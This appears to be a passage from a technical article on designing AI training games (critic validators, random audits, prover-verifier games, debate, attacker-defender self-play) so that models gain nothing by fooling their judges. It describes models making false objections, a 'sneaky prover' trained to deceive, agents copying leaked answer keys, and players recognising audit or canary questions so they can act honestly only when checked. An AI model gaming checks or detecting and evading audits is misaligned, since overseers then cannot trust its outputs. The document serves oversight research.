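Fact-checking can also settle disputes about longer texts, if the critic has to make a specific claim. In *RLAC*, Wu et al. (2026) trained a critic to name the most likely fault in a piece of writing or code, such as a factual error or an input the code can't handle. An external validator then checks only whether that fault exists, so the critic gains nothing by condemning a correct answer in strong language.

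This approach needs fewer checks than verifying everything, and *RLAC* reports that it produces more accurate text and code than exhaustive checking or a learned reward model. A critic that kept learning also worked better than a fixed one, which agrees with DeepMind's preliminary runs. Errors still get through if the critic doesn't name them or the validator can't check them, such as a weak argument in an essay.

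### Auditing a random share of verdicts

When checking every verdict against the ground truth is too expensive, trainers can check some at random and fine the players they catch. Suppose a critic that concedes earns 0. If it makes a false objection that nobody audits, it wins 1 with probability f. If an audit exposes the objection, it loses F. With an audit rate of p, a false objection earns on average:

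(1 − p)f − pF

This is negative, so that conceding is better, when:

p > f/(f + F)

If the judge upholds 30% of false objections and the fine is as large as a win, the trainers need to audit more than 0.3/1.3 = 23% of verdicts. The table gives the minimum for other cases.

| False objections that the judge upholds (f) | Fine of 1 | Fine of 3 | Fine of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 23% | 9% | 3% |
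| 90% | 47% | 23% | 9% |
| 100% | 50% | 25% | 10% |

An audit rate that works at the start of training may become too low as the critic gets better at persuading the judge. Auditing slightly more than the shares in the bottom row avoids this problem, because it makes false objections unprofitable even if the judge believes every one.

Heavy fines discourage honest critics who aren't certain, which limits their use as a substitute for frequent audits. Suppose the judge upholds 90% of true objections and 30% of false ones. The critic earns 1 if the judge upholds an unaudited objection or an audit confirms it, and pays a fine if an audit finds it false. With a 10% audit rate and a fine of 3, an objection is worth making if it has more than a 3% chance of being right. With a fine of 9, it needs a 41% chance, so the critic would keep quiet about many real errors.

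Rare fines also make the training signal noisy. At a 10% audit rate, none of the false objections in a group of eight is audited 43% of the time, and training then teaches the critic to make more of them. On average the fines outweigh this effect, but some training algorithms rescale the rewards within each group, which weakens a rare, heavy fine. The formula is therefore best treated as a lower limit.

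Trainers also need the correct answers to the questions they audit. They can mix questions with known answers into the rest, but a critic that learns to recognise those questions could be honest only on them. The closest evidence suggests that random audits may not work, because outside checking kept majority rewards from collapsing only when the trainers chose the problems deliberately.

Wahi accidentally found a kind of audit that takes fewer resources. The answer key for one of the 47 contract tests wrongly required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. No honest agent would do that, so the perfect scores showed that agents had been copying the answers. Wahi now plants impossible tests on purpose and calls them canary cases. They can expose a leak that nobody has thought of, but an agent that recognised one could fail it deliberately.

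### Retraining the judge alongside the players

The judges in the Qwen and DeepMind debate experiments never learned from their mistakes, so the same tricks kept working. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) retrained the judge in rounds, using school arithmetic problems with known answers. A large model had to write convincing solutions in two roles, correct ones as the helpful prover and wrong ones as the sneaky prover.

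In each round, a much smaller model first learned to judge solutions from earlier provers, half of them correct and half wrong. It then stayed fixed while the provers trained against it. The rewards compared the judge's score for a solution with the average for other solutions to the same problem:

| Judge's score | Helpful prover's reward | Sneaky prover's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 above average, solution correct | 0.4 | −0.4 |
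| 0.4 above average, solution wrong | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| Below average, correct or wrong | −1 | −1 |

The helpful prover loses when it convinces the judge of a wrong answer, but this protection depends on the answer key. The sneaky prover has a strong incentive to fool the judge, and the next judge trains on its successes.

Kirchner and colleagues measured progress by training new attackers against each judge. The attackers generally needed more training to fool judges from later rounds. One judge's initial training used a hundredth of the prover's computation, and after the first round no attack on it succeeded within 8,000 steps. When the fraction was a thousandth, two of the three types of attack kept succeeding until round 4. A judge trained with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computation made the training unstable, and a judge as large as the prover did not become harder to fool. The researchers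 suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a judge similar to itself.

They also gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. A model trained only for correct answers became the most accurate, but people found its solutions slower and harder to judge, and late in training much of its text was unintelligible. When the judges were retrained, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately in later rounds. However, the helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax.

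The method also trains a skilled deceiver. In a pilot study, people became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors over the rounds, though the researchers warn that the study had design flaws. In another version, they dropped the two roles and rewarded the prover only for the judge's score. Retraining again made most judges harder to exploit, but people were not significantly better at judging the solutions.

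Retraining thus makes the judge harder to fool. It also requires correct answers, which trainers could use to reward correctness directly. Retraining the judge gives them solutions that people can follow and a judge that they might use where no answer key exists. Kirchner and colleagues used a single set of problems, so they could not test whether the judge's skill carries over to other problems.

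Later researchers have tried to avoid the loss of accuracy. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), one model solves the problem and another, the translator, turns the solution into a proof that the judge can check, so the solver can be trained for correctness. A sneaky translator is given the correct answer so that it can argue for a wrong one.

Other work aims for stronger guarantees. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes limits on false acceptance that hold for every strategy from limits on the average error over a set of tasks. Only the first kind is reassuring for trainers, because training pushes a player toward the cases where the judge is unusually weak. The paper describes a 2025 method called Self-Proving Models, which uses a fixed, hand-written judge that must reject wrong answers from any prover. This removes the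 incentive to defend a wrong answer, but it only works for tasks where someone can write such a judge. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) studies judges that learn to check reasoning step by step, with guarantees that also cover a player that is deceptive or still in training.

### Giving the judge a critic's help

Trainers can also keep the same judge and add a critic to help it. In Elasky and colleagues' tests, the critic could agree or disagree with the proposer, so it didn't have to attack correct work. The critic helped only if it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked its claims.

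In the three pairs of models where the critic helped, the judge worked through the problem itself in at least 91% of the reviewed debates where it reached the right verdict. In the gpt-oss pair, one of those that did not benefit, the rate was 67–82% without a critic and only 16–31% with one. The judge seems to have relied on the critic's opinion instead of working through the problem.

Trainers can test for both conditions beforehand on a sample of questions with known answers. The help also takes fairly little computation, since a single critique produced nearly all the benefit and further rounds of argument added nothing. On programming problems, doubling the number of speakers defending the answer did not produce the same improvement. Arcadia Alignment suggests letting critics think in private first. Its critics could not, and they often listed several supposed faults before finding a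 real one, so the judge already had reason to doubt them when they found it.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky and colleagues, 2026), an update that added mathematics, compared debate with letting the proposer defend its answer alone. Debate improved verdicts in five of eight combinations of models and tasks, by 6 to 14 percentage points when correct and wrong answers count equally. One of the five, mathematics with gpt-oss, is weak evidence for critics. The judge there scored 0.75 on a related measure both with a debate and when it saw only the solution. The proposer's defence alone had lowered the score to 0.68, so adding the critic only restored it.

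The update also shows how much a judge can depend on its critic. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall, a measure of how often it recognises the kind of answer it is given, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Critics make more mistakes on hard questions, which explains part of the drop. But the researchers conclude that the judge was probably following the critic much of the time, even though it had been instructed to solve the problem itself.

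A judge like this is safe only while the critic tries to be accurate. If training rewards the critic for rejections, a judge that defers to the critic will uphold most false objections, and the critic will soon make more of them. One commenter on the update objected that the method "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", because nobody in it has to argue against the truth. The researchers agreed that it isn't adversarial and said they want to test it in training.

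### Defining what a valid win must preserve

A player can sometimes win by changing the task. A designer can block this by specifying what a player must leave unchanged for its win to count. One such rule is that an Arena entry must be the same model that the company releases.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, built such a condition into the rewards of a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it, and the defender responds. Automatic classifiers then decide whether the rewritten request is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the defender refused. If each part of the reward is worth 1, the defender's main rewards are:

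| Rewritten request | Defender's response | Reward for a harmless response | Reward for refusing or answering correctly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Answers harmlessly | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Harmless | Refuses | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful | Refuses | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Harmful | Gives a harmful answer | −1 | −1 | −2 |

If half the requests are harmless, a defender that refuses everything averages a reward of 1, while one that responds correctly to both kinds averages 2. But if the attacker made every request harmful, refusing everything would also earn 2, and the defender would have no reason to learn to tell the two kinds apart. To keep both kinds in training, a faithfulness condition gives the attacker a bonus when the rewritten request stays in its original category and a penalty when it doesn't.

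The condition penalizes changing the category but doesn't prevent it, since a big enough win could outweigh the penalty. Giving an invalid win no reward would remove the incentive. Even then, the rule would protect only the category. A rewritten request that stays in the same category can be about something completely different and still count as faithful.

The researchers also prove that, at equilibrium in a simplified version of the game, the defender's response to every request is safe. If some request led to a harmful response, the attacker would use it, and the defender would do better by refusing, which earns zero. But "safe" here means rated safe by the reward model, so a response that fools the reward model also satisfies the guarantee.

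### Changing the turns, the length or the critic's pay

Word limits stopped DeepMind's critic from overwhelming the judge. A right of reply helped DeepMind's weakened judge, but Elasky and colleagues saw no benefit from extra turns. This may be because their critic was untrained and free to agree, so it had little incentive to invent anything that needed correcting. Neither rule changes what the critic gains when a false objection succeeds.

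The order in which a judge writes its reasons and its score can also matter. Wahi tried to bring a judge's ratings of 54 collections of code closer to reference ratings, most of which came from another model that had been adjusted to match human experts. Four rounds of changes to the judge's scoring instructions brought no lasting improvement. Making the judge write its reasons before its score then raised exact agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. Like commit-first judging, this change controls when the judge settles on an answer, but it doesn't make the judge solve the task independently.

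Changing the critic's reward addresses the incentive directly. Under DeepMind's rules, a critic that conceded received little or no reward. In the discussion of their update, Elasky and colleagues describe a different rule, under which one player gains and the other loses when they disagree. When they agree, both receive nothing if they are right and lose if they are wrong.

If gains and losses are both 1, a false objection that the judge upholds with probability f earns on average:

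f − (1 − f) = 2f − 1

At f = 0.3, this is −0.4, so conceding is better even without audits. At f = 0.7, it is 0.4, so attacking correct work is again better than conceding. The rule removes the incentive only when the judge rejects more than half of false objections.

It can also lower the necessary audit rate. With f = 0.7 and a fine of 1, the rate falls from 41% to 0.4/1.4 = 29%. The penalty for agreeing on a wrong answer is harder to apply, because the judge has to notice an error that neither player has mentioned.

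Kenton and colleagues tried rewarding the critic for correct verdicts, which requires knowing the correct answers. Prover-estimator debate instead replaces the critic with a player that, in theory, does best by stating accurate probabilities, at least when the arguments aren't fragile.

### The designs compared

The table includes designs from earlier cases. "Removes" means that training no longer rewards manipulation under the stated condition, and "raises the price" means that training still rewards a good enough trick.

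| Design | Effect on the incentive | Evidence | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed checks of answers, code or proofs | Removes the incentive to persuade, but not to attack the checker | Wahi's safeguards stopped 13 changes in about fifty rounds | Leaked answers, wrong labels and gaps in the checks |
| Validator for the critic's objections | Removes it where the validator is reliable | Wu et al. report more accurate text and code | Faults that the critic misses or nobody can check |
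| Random audits | Removes it if audits are frequent enough for the fine | Calculation only | Players may recognise the audited questions |
| Retrained judge | Raises the price | Kirchner and colleagues' later judges took longer to fool | Needs correct answers and trains a deceiver |
| Help from a critic | Raises the price | Elasky and colleagues found fewer false acceptances in three of five pairs | The judge may follow a critic that is wrong |
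| Conditions for a valid win | Removes the tricks it names if invalid wins earn nothing | Liu and colleagues used a milder version in training | Unforeseen tricks and errors by the classifiers |
| Word limits and a right of reply | Raises the price | Kenton and colleagues' judge stayed reliable for longer | Short false objections, and true ones that need more space |
| Charging the critic for lost disagreements | Removes it while most false objections fail | Calculation only | The critic may learn to win more than half |
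| Commit-first judging | Raises the price | False acceptances fell from 71.9% to 1.2% in arithmetic | Mistakes that the judge and player share |
| Panels of judges | Raises the price slightly | Three judges together accepted 55% of wrong answers, the strictest alone 57% | Biases that the judges share |
| Prover-estimator debate | Removes it in theory | Proof, but neither player clearly improved in the first training test | Fragile arguments and errors in the final human check |
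| Style control | Raises the price of winning by length and formatting | Some chatbots' ranks changed after the correction | Flattery and confident false statements |
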